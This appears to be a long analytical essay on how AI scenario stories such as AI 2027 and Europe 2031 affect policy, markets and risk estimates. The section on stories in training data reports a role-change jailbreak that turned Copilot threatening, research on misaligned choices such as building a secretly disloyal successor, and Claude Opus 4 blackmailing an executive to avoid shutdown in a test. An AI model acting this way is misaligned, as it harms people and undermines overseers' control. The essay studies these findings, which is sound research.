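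The story spread quickly in Brussels. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* repeats a *Guardian* report that members of the European Parliament had read it and that it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. The best evidence that it had an effect comes from a critic, Frederike, who attended many closed meetings after it came out. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, she says that within weeks people stopped asking how Europe could achieve sovereignty and started saying that it needed access to the leading American models, whatever it had to give up in return. She disliked this change, so she had no reason to exaggerate the story's success, although a critic may overrate the importance of what she is criticising. She doubts that the agreement goes deep, because after nearly every meeting someone quietly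 gave her a card and asked to hear more.

But there is a strong alternative explanation for the sudden worry in Brussels about losing access to American AI. Two days after the story appeared, according to Schaefer, the American government demanded that Anthropic stop foreigners, and anyone outside the United States, from using its newest model, Fable. The story may have shaped how people in Brussels interpreted this news, or the news alone may have been enough to worry them. Because the two came so close together, we can't tell which from meetings held weeks later.

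*Europe 2031* had placed the first such block in 2029, about three years too late, and readers took the error as a sign that the scenario was right. *AI 2027* lost credibility when its authors moved their dates later by a similar amount. Both were errors of timing, but a warning looks urgent when events come earlier than it predicted and foolish when they come later.

*Europe 2031* mainly recommends building data centres very fast, with lighter regulation, in partnership with American cloud companies that would guarantee access in return. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message*, Juijn said he would ideally want European owners and sustainable power, but no longer thinks this feasible. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that such a partnership would give Europe a false sense of security, and suggested building on its strengths in chip-making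 equipment and specialised models. Juijn replied that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres, but only if they were in Europe.

Frederike's deeper complaint is that the narrative form leaves out an outcome planners also need to consider. The story shows in detail what happens if Europe fails to act and the story's predictions are right. It contains no scene in which Europe spends billions, suspends some democratic rules, ties itself more closely to three American companies, and then finds that the predictions were wrong. The story probably helped put access to frontier models on the agenda in Brussels, though the evidence is one witness's account, reported second-hand by the *Guardian*. There is no sign yet that any European decision depended on it.

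### A memo from 2028 and a bad Monday

Investors decide faster than governments, and their decisions show up in prices. On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small firm called Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has jumped and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). AI has replaced many office workers, who now spend less, and loans to software companies are going bad. AI agents avoid card fees, which hurts Visa and Mastercard, and quickly built rivals displace delivery apps such as DoorDash. The preface calls the memo a scenario, not a prediction.

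Share prices fell the next day. The index figures below are from Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026), and the figures for companies the memo mentioned are from Vlastelica and Ford (2026), in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*:

| Index or shares | Change on 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −1.7% |
| Nasdaq composite | −1.1% |
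| Russell 2000 (smaller companies) | −1.6% |
| DoorDash, American Express, KKR, Blackstone | −6% or worse |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | −4% or worse |

Some commentators attributed most of the market's fall to the memo. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, told Vlastelica and Ford that "a literal work of fiction" had sent the market into a tailspin. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this might be the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

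The scenario was only part of the explanation, because at least three other things happened. On the Friday, the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and he announced a new 10% tariff the same day, then raised it to 15% on the Saturday. On the Monday, Anthropic published a post about using its Claude Code tool to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments run on IBM machines. IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their worst day since October 2000, and Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) links the fall to the post. Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, also warned of bankruptcies among software companies.

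Investors were nervous about AI before the memo appeared. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 had fallen 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold companies that AI might hurt. That drop, which the memo could not have caused, was larger than the one on the 23rd. In his report on the 23rd, Choe listed the tariffs as the first reason for the fall and fear of AI as the second. Edwards (2026) blamed the panic on two sources, one real (the tariffs) and one fictitious.

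The timing within the day also makes it less clear that the memo caused the fall. The memo had been public since Sunday, so traders could have sold as soon as the market opened on Monday. Yet Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before falling. Perhaps it took a few hours for enough people to read a long document, or to notice that others were reading it, or traders may have sold for another reason.

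The falls in individual shares are better evidence of the memo's effect than the falls in the indices. A tariff on imports doesn't readily explain why American Express fell six times as much as the market, and the memo had given specific reasons why card companies would suffer. But the memo focused on companies that looked vulnerable to AI, so any new scare about AI would probably have hit the same ones. A proper test would compare the share price of each company in the memo with that of a similar company it left out, minute by minute as the memo spread. Without that test, we can conclude only that the memo probably helped determine which shares fell on Monday, and how much it contributed to the fall in the whole market is unknown.

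Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, takes a similar view. He told Oninvest that investors were already worried and that their anxiety peaked when the essay described a worst case. Some people wondered whether the firm stood to gain, but Oninvest reports that Citrini had no bets against DoorDash, American Express or ServiceNow, another company in the essay whose shares fell.

Even if the memo had caused the whole 1% fall, investors needn't have believed its story. If the probability of a 38% crash rose by 2.7 percentage points and nothing else changed, the expected value of the index would fall by 38% × 2.7%, or about 1%. A trader could therefore think the story very unlikely and still have a reason to sell a little. If investors really had overlooked this remote danger, prices should have responded this way.

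Most officials who mentioned the memo rejected it. Claims Journal (2026) quotes Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calling it "an interesting piece of science fiction". Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that it overstated the effect on jobs, according to a news report quoted by MishTalk. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore objected more specifically that even if the technology developed as described, the economy would follow the memo's path only under extreme and improbable conditions. Governments, then, only cited the memo, but it probably changed some investors' decisions. Of all the recent AI scenarios, it has the best claim to have done so.

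### Do stories narrow the choices?

A scenario can also affect policy without changing a particular decision, by making some options seem natural and others unthinkable. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about AI risk do this. They use the idea of a *sociotechnical imaginary*, a term from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff for a shared picture of a future society and the technology that would support it. They compare three texts:

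- "The Problem", by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which predicts human extinction unless governments can halt AI development
- "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", by the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks technology will solve almost everything if governments stay out of the way
- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on the harm that AI does to marginalised people now

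The three texts agree on almost nothing, but Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each presents the future as fixed unless people soon adopt the author's remedy. Readers who accept the first text are left with central control of AI, and those who accept the second with no control, so they overlook less dramatic policies, such as watching how systems behave in use and adjusting the rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev see traces of this thinking in law. For example, President Biden's 2023 order on AI set reporting rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This threshold uses computing power as a proxy for danger and leaves out what happens once people use the model.

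The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Oldenburg and Papyshev use one text to represent each movement, and none of the three is a narrative scenario. A manifesto and a law may resemble each other only because their writers faced the same problem. A computing threshold, for instance, appeals to regulators whatever their views because they can check it before anyone uses the model. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers, and they suggest interviewing the people involved.

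The main reply, at least on the race with China, is that policymakers already thought in those terms. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that official AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments may even have influenced the scenarios. Kokotajlo's team couldn't write a believable ending in which governments gained more time, and they wrote a race partly because the governments they were describing already believed in one.

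This answers the charge that *AI 2027* invented the race, but a story can still narrow the choices of someone who already leans one way. Vance already had a view about China, and he kept it after reading a scenario in which both branches include a race. *Europe 2031* is a better example of this narrowing. If Frederike's account of the meetings is right, the discussion moved within weeks from how Europe could become less dependent to a demand for one particular answer. The interviews that Oldenburg and Papyshev propose would be a good way to check, if the interviewers asked people which options they had stopped discussing as well as which stories they had read.

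## Can a scenario help to bring about what it describes?

A scenario that narrows what officials discuss might also make the events it describes more likely. Critics worry that *AI 2027* could do this in two ways. People who read that a race is coming may decide they should race too, and AI systems trained on stories about hostile AI may learn to behave like the villains.

### Warnings that spoil their own score

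A *self-fulfilling* forecast comes true because people believed it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and withdraw their money. A *self-defeating* forecast turns out wrong because people believed it. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Jessica Dai mentions a possible case from 2016, when forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton so strongly that some of her supporters may not have bothered to vote. This explanation is hard to check because, as Dai notes, nobody will volunteer that they stayed at home for this reason.

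Forecasts that change what people do are hard to score. Suppose a forecaster warns of 100 separate disasters, each with a 30% chance if nobody acts. Governments believe her and take precautions that cut each chance to 5%. About five disasters happen instead of 30, so she seems to have exaggerated sixfold. A rival who said 5% all along looks accurate, although about 25 more disasters would have happened if governments had listened to him instead. Scoring is even harder for AI catastrophe because it is a single case, not one of a hundred.

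A forecaster could try to allow for her own influence on the risk. Suppose the risk is 40% if she says nothing, and every ten points of risk she announces frighten governments into reducing it by five points. If she announces 40%, the risk falls to 20% and her forecast is wrong. Her forecast is right only if she announces roughly 27%, but the risk is then 27% instead of 20%. Exaggerating to reduce the risk probably works only once or twice, since officials who notice will discount her next warning.

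A more honest solution is to forecast what will happen if nobody acts, as Kokotajlo's team has done since August 2026, though nobody can score such a forecast once somebody acts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "reflexivity" in their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

### Talking rivals into a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that a race to build AI, or even just describing AI development as a race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the description had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they also looked for other ways to describe the situation that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019),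 published by the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argued that the story of an "AI arms race" creates risks of its own.

Whether talk can start a race depends on what the rivals want. Here are invented scores for how good each outcome would be for one government:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

Both sides do best if both are careful. If we think the rival is 75% likely to be careful, being careful is worth 3 on average and racing is worth 2.75, so we hold back. Now suppose a persuasive story lowers our estimate to 60%. Being careful is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so we race. The rival notices and races too, and the story comes true, although both sides wanted to avoid it.

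If we change the 3 in the table to a 5, beating a careful rival becomes the best outcome, and racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The story then makes no difference, because the race would have happened anyway. People who worry about race rhetoric assume something like the original table, while people who call the race inevitable assume the changed one.

Dai describes how the belief that another country wants to escalate can sustain itself. Officials who hold it interpret everything that country does as escalation and respond in kind, which drives further escalation.

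Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic who studies AI's effects on society, criticized *AI 2027* more broadly soon after it appeared. She thought its emphasis on accuracy and on its authors' credentials would make the events look inevitable, especially to readers new to the subject. She also complained that the authors' hope that the story wouldn't come true was buried in a footnote. Huang prefers to see the future as something people construct, and she wanted the scenario to show where they could change course. In the scenario, AI instead spreads through the economy as if nobody had to decide to use it, and humanity's fate depends on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6.

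A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing and discouraging. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, mostly approves of trying to frighten people into action, but suspects that the fear may end up harming the cause of AI safety. The danger that readers with no power may give up is different from the danger of racing, in which readers who run a company or a ministry may speed up.

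*AI 2027* includes a human choice, the committee's vote, and follows both results, so the charge that it hides human choice is only partly fair. But players in the team's war games saw much more, because they made decisions and immediately saw the consequences, whereas readers get a single path up to the vote. Huang and Dai suggest letting readers explore many branches, and Dai would have liked each tipping point to come with the action that could have changed the outcome. Dai also gives the scenario some credit for describing a route to the future, which a yes-or-no prediction market doesn't do.

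According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that his team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said recommendations would come later, when readers understood where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to having a few powerful people influence events behind the scenes. Huang thinks Kokotajlo underrates his influence and asks why the team didn't wait and publish the story and the recommendations together. The team has since published its recommendations as the "Plan A" of *AI 2040*.

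Kokotajlo sounded more worried in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He expects AI companies to use *AI 2027* to raise money and to excuse cutting corners on safety, which he said keeps him up at night a bit. He defended the scenario by saying that the companies would find another excuse without it, and that the public needs to know what is coming. He argued that it would be silly to keep quiet about a bus heading for a cliff in case the driver accelerates.

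He is probably right about the excuses. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting a race with China through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. They have little need for *AI 2027* as another excuse, though a warning from a former OpenAI researcher may persuade people who would ignore an advertisement. The comparison with the bus is weaker, because a race has several drivers, and one who would happily brake may accelerate if he expects the others to. Vance's answer about China shows that a reader can come away from the scenario worried about losing the race, although he had that worry before he read it.

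One small experiment has tested how a crisis story affects expectations of cooperation. Its 42 participants came from a Telegram channel associated with the forum LessWrong. About half first imagined being the American president. In the story, China's AI has begun improving itself rapidly, and China plans to give it control of its systems, including the military, within days or weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate attack. In this group 38%, or about eight people, authorised it. Both groups then estimated the chance that the United States and China would cooperate in four ways during the next 100 years:

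| Form of cooperation | No crisis story | After the crisis story |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

People who had read about the crisis gave higher estimates for all four. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.04, meaning differences at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the story had no effect.

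This is very weak evidence, because each group had only about 21 people. Assuming that individual answers to the first question had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is reasonable for questions like this, the margin of error on the nine-point difference would be about 18 points either way. The true effect could then be anything from a nine-point fall to a 27-point rise. The results for the four questions also aren't independent, because someone who is hopeful about inspections will probably be hopeful about a pause.

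The experiment also measured what participants expected governments to do over a century, not what participants would do themselves. A participant could order the attack and still think such a crisis would eventually frighten both countries into a treaty. The results don't support the idea that crisis stories make people expect less cooperation, but such stories could still make leaders more willing to race.

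### Stories in the training data

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, using an enormous amount of writing from the internet. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that at this stage, called pretraining, the model has no default personality and can imitate many characters. Its developer then trains it to play one character, usually a friendly assistant. In February 2024, users found that they could disrupt this character in Microsoft's Copilot by telling it that its name was "SupremacyAGI" and that the law required them to worship it. Copilot often adopted the role, demanding obedience and threatening people who refused, until Microsoft blocked the prompt. The worry is that a model told only that it is an AI will also draw on the AI characters it has read about, many of which are murderous.

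Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models that differed mainly in the writing about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most writing about AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, including imitation news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

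The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor. The model had to choose between building a successor that accepts its developers' goals and building one that secretly shares its own. Some of the questions came from articles and similar texts, and the artificial documents described situations like those. The others came from textbooks, and the researchers made no documents to match them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

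| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the share of misaligned answers by six points on the article questions but didn't raise it on the textbook questions, so the model trained on them may have learned about particular situations without becoming worse in general. Removing writing about AI lowered the share on both sets of questions, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing, so we can't tell from the improvement how much harm the hostile stories did.

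All four models then received the same further training as assistants, including some on safety. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. But they found lasting increases in misalignment when they added documents about badly behaved AI only near the end of pretraining.

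These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind. They also added five billion tokens of documents during the main stage of pretraining, about 100,000 times the length of a 50,000-token scenario. A single story is therefore unlikely to matter much by itself, though a famous one also leads people to write thousands of reviews, arguments and summaries.

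Anthropic reported related findings about its own models in May 2026. In a 2025 experiment, it had given Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and in some versions of the test the model resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude why*, published by Anthropic, concludes that this behaviour came largely from pretraining and that later training had failed to discourage it. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the company said it believed the original source was text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

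The second claim goes further than the first. Anthropic trained a smaller model with a reduced version of its later safety training and found that the bad behaviour decreased only slightly, which is a reason to look for the cause in pretraining. But the internet also has many stories about people who blackmail others to save themselves, and a model could have learned from those.

The evidence for the remedy is stronger than the evidence for the cause. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories resembled the test. Models that started out more aligned stayed more aligned during further training that rewarded harmless behaviour. That training pushed in the same direction, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last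 through training that rewards getting results by any means. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that two models given identical later training could adopt different values depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. It also admits that its checks can't yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

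### Raccoons in the rocket

Kokotajlo worries much less about AIs training on his work than about companies citing it. He compared an AI that would seize power because it had read *AI 2027* to a rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should take the raccoons out, but the astronauts still shouldn't board. He would happily remove *AI 2027* from the training data, but he thinks a company whose safety depended on doing so would understand its AI so poorly that something else would probably go wrong.

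This is good advice for a careful company, but it doesn't cover a careless one that goes ahead anyway, as OpenBrain does in the race ending. Suppose its AI has a 10% chance of turning against people, and stories about hostile AI raise that to 11%. Nobody should have trusted the AI at 10%, but the stories still add a percentage point of risk for everyone else. No one has measured the real increase for a leading model, and it could be zero.

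His answer also considers only removing the stories, while the experiments of 2026 suggest that companies can do more good by adding better ones. In Tice and colleagues' helpful documents, the AI often considers the harmful action and then rejects it. A scenario writer could include an AI like that without making the danger less clear to human readers. For example, one copy of Agent-4 could find the plan to build a disloyal successor, refuse to help, and tell the staff why.

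## How can a story be turned into an estimate of risk?

A minister who has read a story about an AI-designed epidemic may want to know how much to spend on preventing one. She needs estimates of how often such an epidemic would happen and how much damage it would do, and the story contains neither. Insurers call the work of making such estimates *underwriting*. They normally start from past claims, but AI catastrophes have produced none. A more basic problem is that someone has to imagine an event before anyone can assign it a probability.

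In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose combining storytelling with underwriting to address both problems. They contrast AI with medicine, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver but knows what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs. With AI, the list of things that could go wrong is incomplete. People also tend to assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

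### A car bomb in Atlanta

The proposal builds on an exercise that the US Treasury already runs. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers had little idea how to price terrorism risk. In 2002 Congress created a programme under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. The programme was supposed to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built up the capacity to cover terrorism themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

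The Treasury collects information from insurers every year, and the larger ones must also answer questions about a hypothetical attack, which is new each time (Federal Register, 2026). In the 2024 version, quoted by Carpenter and colleagues, a car bomb goes off at 11 a.m. on a named street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres to the north-east. These insurers have to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical treatment in the area.

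Nobody has ever carried out such an attack, but an insurer can still estimate its losses because the scenario gives a precise location. The insurer knows which buildings it covers in that part of Atlanta, what they are worth and how many people work in them. Officials can then use the results. *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, used three years of these scenarios to estimate how losses would be divided. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) also models cyberattacks, including one in which attackers demand a ransom from an email provider.

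The Atlanta questions cover only the losses from such a bomb, not how often terrorists would set one off. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both, so the exercise is a precedent only for the loss estimates.

### Writers, underwriters and decision-makers

Their process has three steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government office, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
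2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often the event would happen and what it would cost.
3. Decision-makers, or the agency on their behalf, combine these figures with estimates from real events. The agency publishes the story and the new total, then writes another story.

Carpenter and colleagues sort all possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new story moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one, and occasionally an imagined event happens and moves to the first class. They assume that nobody forgets an event, so nothing moves back. The running total never includes the unimagined class, and they warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may grow overconfident and underestimate what is still missing.

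The mathematics comes from insurance and is called a *compound Poisson process*:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here *t* is a length of time in years, *X(t)* is the total loss over that time, and *N(t)* is the number of catastrophes in it. *Z₁* is the loss from the first catastrophe, *Z₂* the loss from the second, and so on. "Poisson" means that catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, λ (lambda), and that a recent one doesn't change the chance of another. "Compound" means that each catastrophe causes a loss of uncertain size, with an average of ξ (xi). The expected loss over *t* years is λ × ξ × *t*.

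For events that have happened, an analyst gets λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging the losses. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both. Here is an invented example for one country:

| Kind of event | Events per year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accidents that have happened, five in ten years | 0.5 | $200 million | $100 million |
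| Imagined: an AI-run cyberattack blacks out a region | 0.02 | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Imagined: terrorists use AI to start an epidemic | 0.001 | $500 billion | $500 million |
| All three | | | $800 million |

An analyst who looks only at past events expects losses of $100 million a year. Adding the two stories raises the estimate to $800 million, mostly because of an epidemic that the underwriters expect once in a thousand years.

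The stories change the spread of losses even more than the average. If each kind of event always costs the same amount, the standard deviation of annual losses rises from about $140 million to about $16 billion. Neither imagined event happens in roughly 98 years out of 100, so a government that set aside $800 million a year would usually have money left over, but would have far too little in a year when one did happen.

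Carpenter and colleagues prove more generally that, for each imagined risk, the analyst who doesn't use stories falls short by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where π is the share of the risk she allows for anyway. If she allowed for half of each risk in the table, she would be $350 million short instead of $700 million.

But her shortfall is measured against the underwriters' total, which may be wrong. Suppose the epidemic's true rate is one in 100,000 years and the other figures are right. The true expected loss is then $305 million a year. The estimate that ignored the stories is $205 million too low, and the one that used them is $495 million too high. The model allows for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates, but it assumes that they average out to zero. The claim that even biased storytelling beats none therefore holds only if the underwriters don't greatly overestimate the risks in the stories.

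### Why separate the groups?

People who have spent weeks making a catastrophe believable are badly placed to judge how likely it is. Underwriters who had no part in writing the scenario can judge it impartially and conclude that it would almost never happen. Carpenter and colleagues consider this separation the critical feature of their design, because it allows the process to lower estimates as well as raise them.

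The term *red line event* refers to an event whose expected cost is high enough for a regulator to ban or delay AI. An official who reads the epidemic story might guess that such an attack would happen once a century. If each attack cost $500 billion, the expected cost would be $5 billion a year, which might be enough for a ban. With the underwriters' figure of once in a thousand years, the expected cost falls to $500 million a year.

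This works only if underwriters become more careful as the stories get worse, which Carpenter and colleagues assume without explaining how. Underwriters seem at least as likely to become less careful, since they have the least evidence about the largest disasters. If they are as frightened as the writers, the process turns their fear into an official estimate. This danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset it.

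Carpenter and colleagues also recommend working on several kinds of risk at once. Total expected loss is the sum across all categories, so leaving one out makes the estimate too low. Analysts will probably also learn less from a second story about a car bomb than from a first story about a power grid. The paper's other recommendation is to keep the rounds of storytelling independent, because groups that approach a problem differently find different things.

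They argue for rich causal detail partly on statistical grounds. In the model, a fuller story reduces the error in the loss estimates, much as the street corner helps the insurers in Atlanta. Detail also shows where somebody could have stopped the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist asks an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it on New York subway trains that 5,000 people ride that morning. The AI company could watch for such requests, and the police could check laboratories when one appears. Underwriters can then price the story with and without these precautions, and the difference roughly shows what they are worth.

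### Problems with the estimates

The frequencies are the weakest part of the estimate. An insurer can work out the damage a bomb would do to an office block from the building's value, but it mostly can't tell how many people are planning to build such a bomb. Nobody has a comparable case for an AI that conceals its goals. Carpenter and colleagues describe the underwriters as experienced at assigning probabilities, but their experience is with fires, storms and burglaries. In the invented example, changing the epidemic from once in a thousand years to once in a hundred raises the expected loss from $800 million a year to $5.3 billion. Thirty years without an epidemic would hardly help to decide between the two rates, since the chance of that happening is 97% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one.

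It is also unclear which event the underwriters should price. The chance of a bomb on that exact corner of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on that date is practically zero, so they presumably have to estimate the frequency of all similar attacks. But one group might count any radioactive bomb in a large American city, and another any large terrorist attack. Widening the class raises the frequency and makes the losses in Atlanta less representative of the average attack.

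Even when the groups are separate, the story can influence the underwriters, because they have to read it. The scenario about Poland raised the estimates of the professional forecasters in Istanbul, though they hadn't written it. One safeguard would be to give some underwriters the full story and others a one-line description of the event, then compare the frequencies they estimate.

Overlapping stories can also inflate the total. Suppose the agency writes another blackout story, with criminals instead of a foreign army behind the attack, and the underwriters again give the frequency of blackouts from any AI-run attack. The same $200 million then enters the sum twice. The sum is valid only if the events don't overlap, but stories rarely define exactly which events they cover. Even when Tetlock's foxes could see the whole list of alternatives, they assigned too much total probability to it.

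The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real catastrophes come in clusters, for example after hackers discover a new weakness, and that one can trigger another, as when a blackout causes a banking panic. They say the model can be adapted to include these links, but someone would then have to estimate them too.

Another difficulty is that terrorists can read published stories, and a misaligned AI could learn from them which attacks people have prepared for and choose a different one. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, although fewer people could then check the estimates.

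Human extinction doesn't fit the method, because no claimants or insurers would survive. An analyst can still assign it a dollar value, but that value then dominates the calculation. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies use, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance per year then adds $80 billion to the expected annual loss, a hundred times the total in the table. Carpenter and colleagues warn against this kind of reasoning and say that imagining the end of the world shouldn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule. Their method is better suited to disasters that would leave most of society intact.

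Even terrorism has remained hard to insure privately. Congress set up a three-year programme in 2002 and has since extended it to the end of 2027. The government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible once the industry's total passes $200 million, up to a limit of $100 billion. Insurers have little reason to want the programme to end, because the government charges them no premium for its share of the risk. The programme's survival therefore doesn't show that insurers have learned nothing from the hypothetical attacks.

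### Working backwards from the catastrophe

Another method is to start with the catastrophe and work out what would have to happen first. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this method for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three *superforecasters*, who are generalists with excellent records on short-term questions.

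Each person first estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named earlier events that would change that estimate and said what the new figure would be. The result is a *conditional tree*, which branches according to whether each event happens. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them.

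The institute ranked questions by *value of information*, meaning how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10%. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and would raise her estimate to 30% if it did. If it doesn't appear, her estimate has to fall to 5%, because 20% × 30% + 80% × 5% = 10%. On the institute's measure, answering the question would remove about 14% of her uncertainty. If the sign had only a 1% chance of appearing, the answer would remove about 0.5%, because she would almost certainly learn very little.

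Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, superforecasters and experts both gave the highest score to the one about whether AI systems will take away many people's ordinary rights. Examples include freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year or keeping 5% of its adults from voting.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 16.8% |
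| Increase if the event happens | 13.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Resulting estimate | About 3% | About 32% |

The experts' estimate starts 67 times as high as the superforecasters'. The event would remove much of that disagreement, but the experts' estimate would still be about ten times as high.

Among the questions drawn from the interviews, those that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites. That comparison overstates their advantage, because it relies on eight superforecasters who had already helped choose which of the 75 questions to keep. One person's strong opinion could also push a question up the ranking. Even the best question overall, about AI causing many deaths while governments respond badly, reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by only about 6%.

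Conditional trees avoid some of the problems with *Dark Speculation*. They don't require an estimate of losses, so extinction is no harder to include than a blackout. From 2030, researchers can also check which events have happened and whether the forecasters revised their estimates as they said they would. But the tree only shows what would move an expert from 17% to 32%, and doesn't justify the initial estimate of 17%.

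The method is useful for testing which events in a story matter to a forecast. A reader of *AI 2027* could ask how much the theft of Agent-2's weights would change her estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If her estimate would hardly change, the theft makes the story more exciting but gives her little information about how likely catastrophe is.

### Are the numbers good enough for governments?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable…* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a figure to a sceptic and reject all of them.

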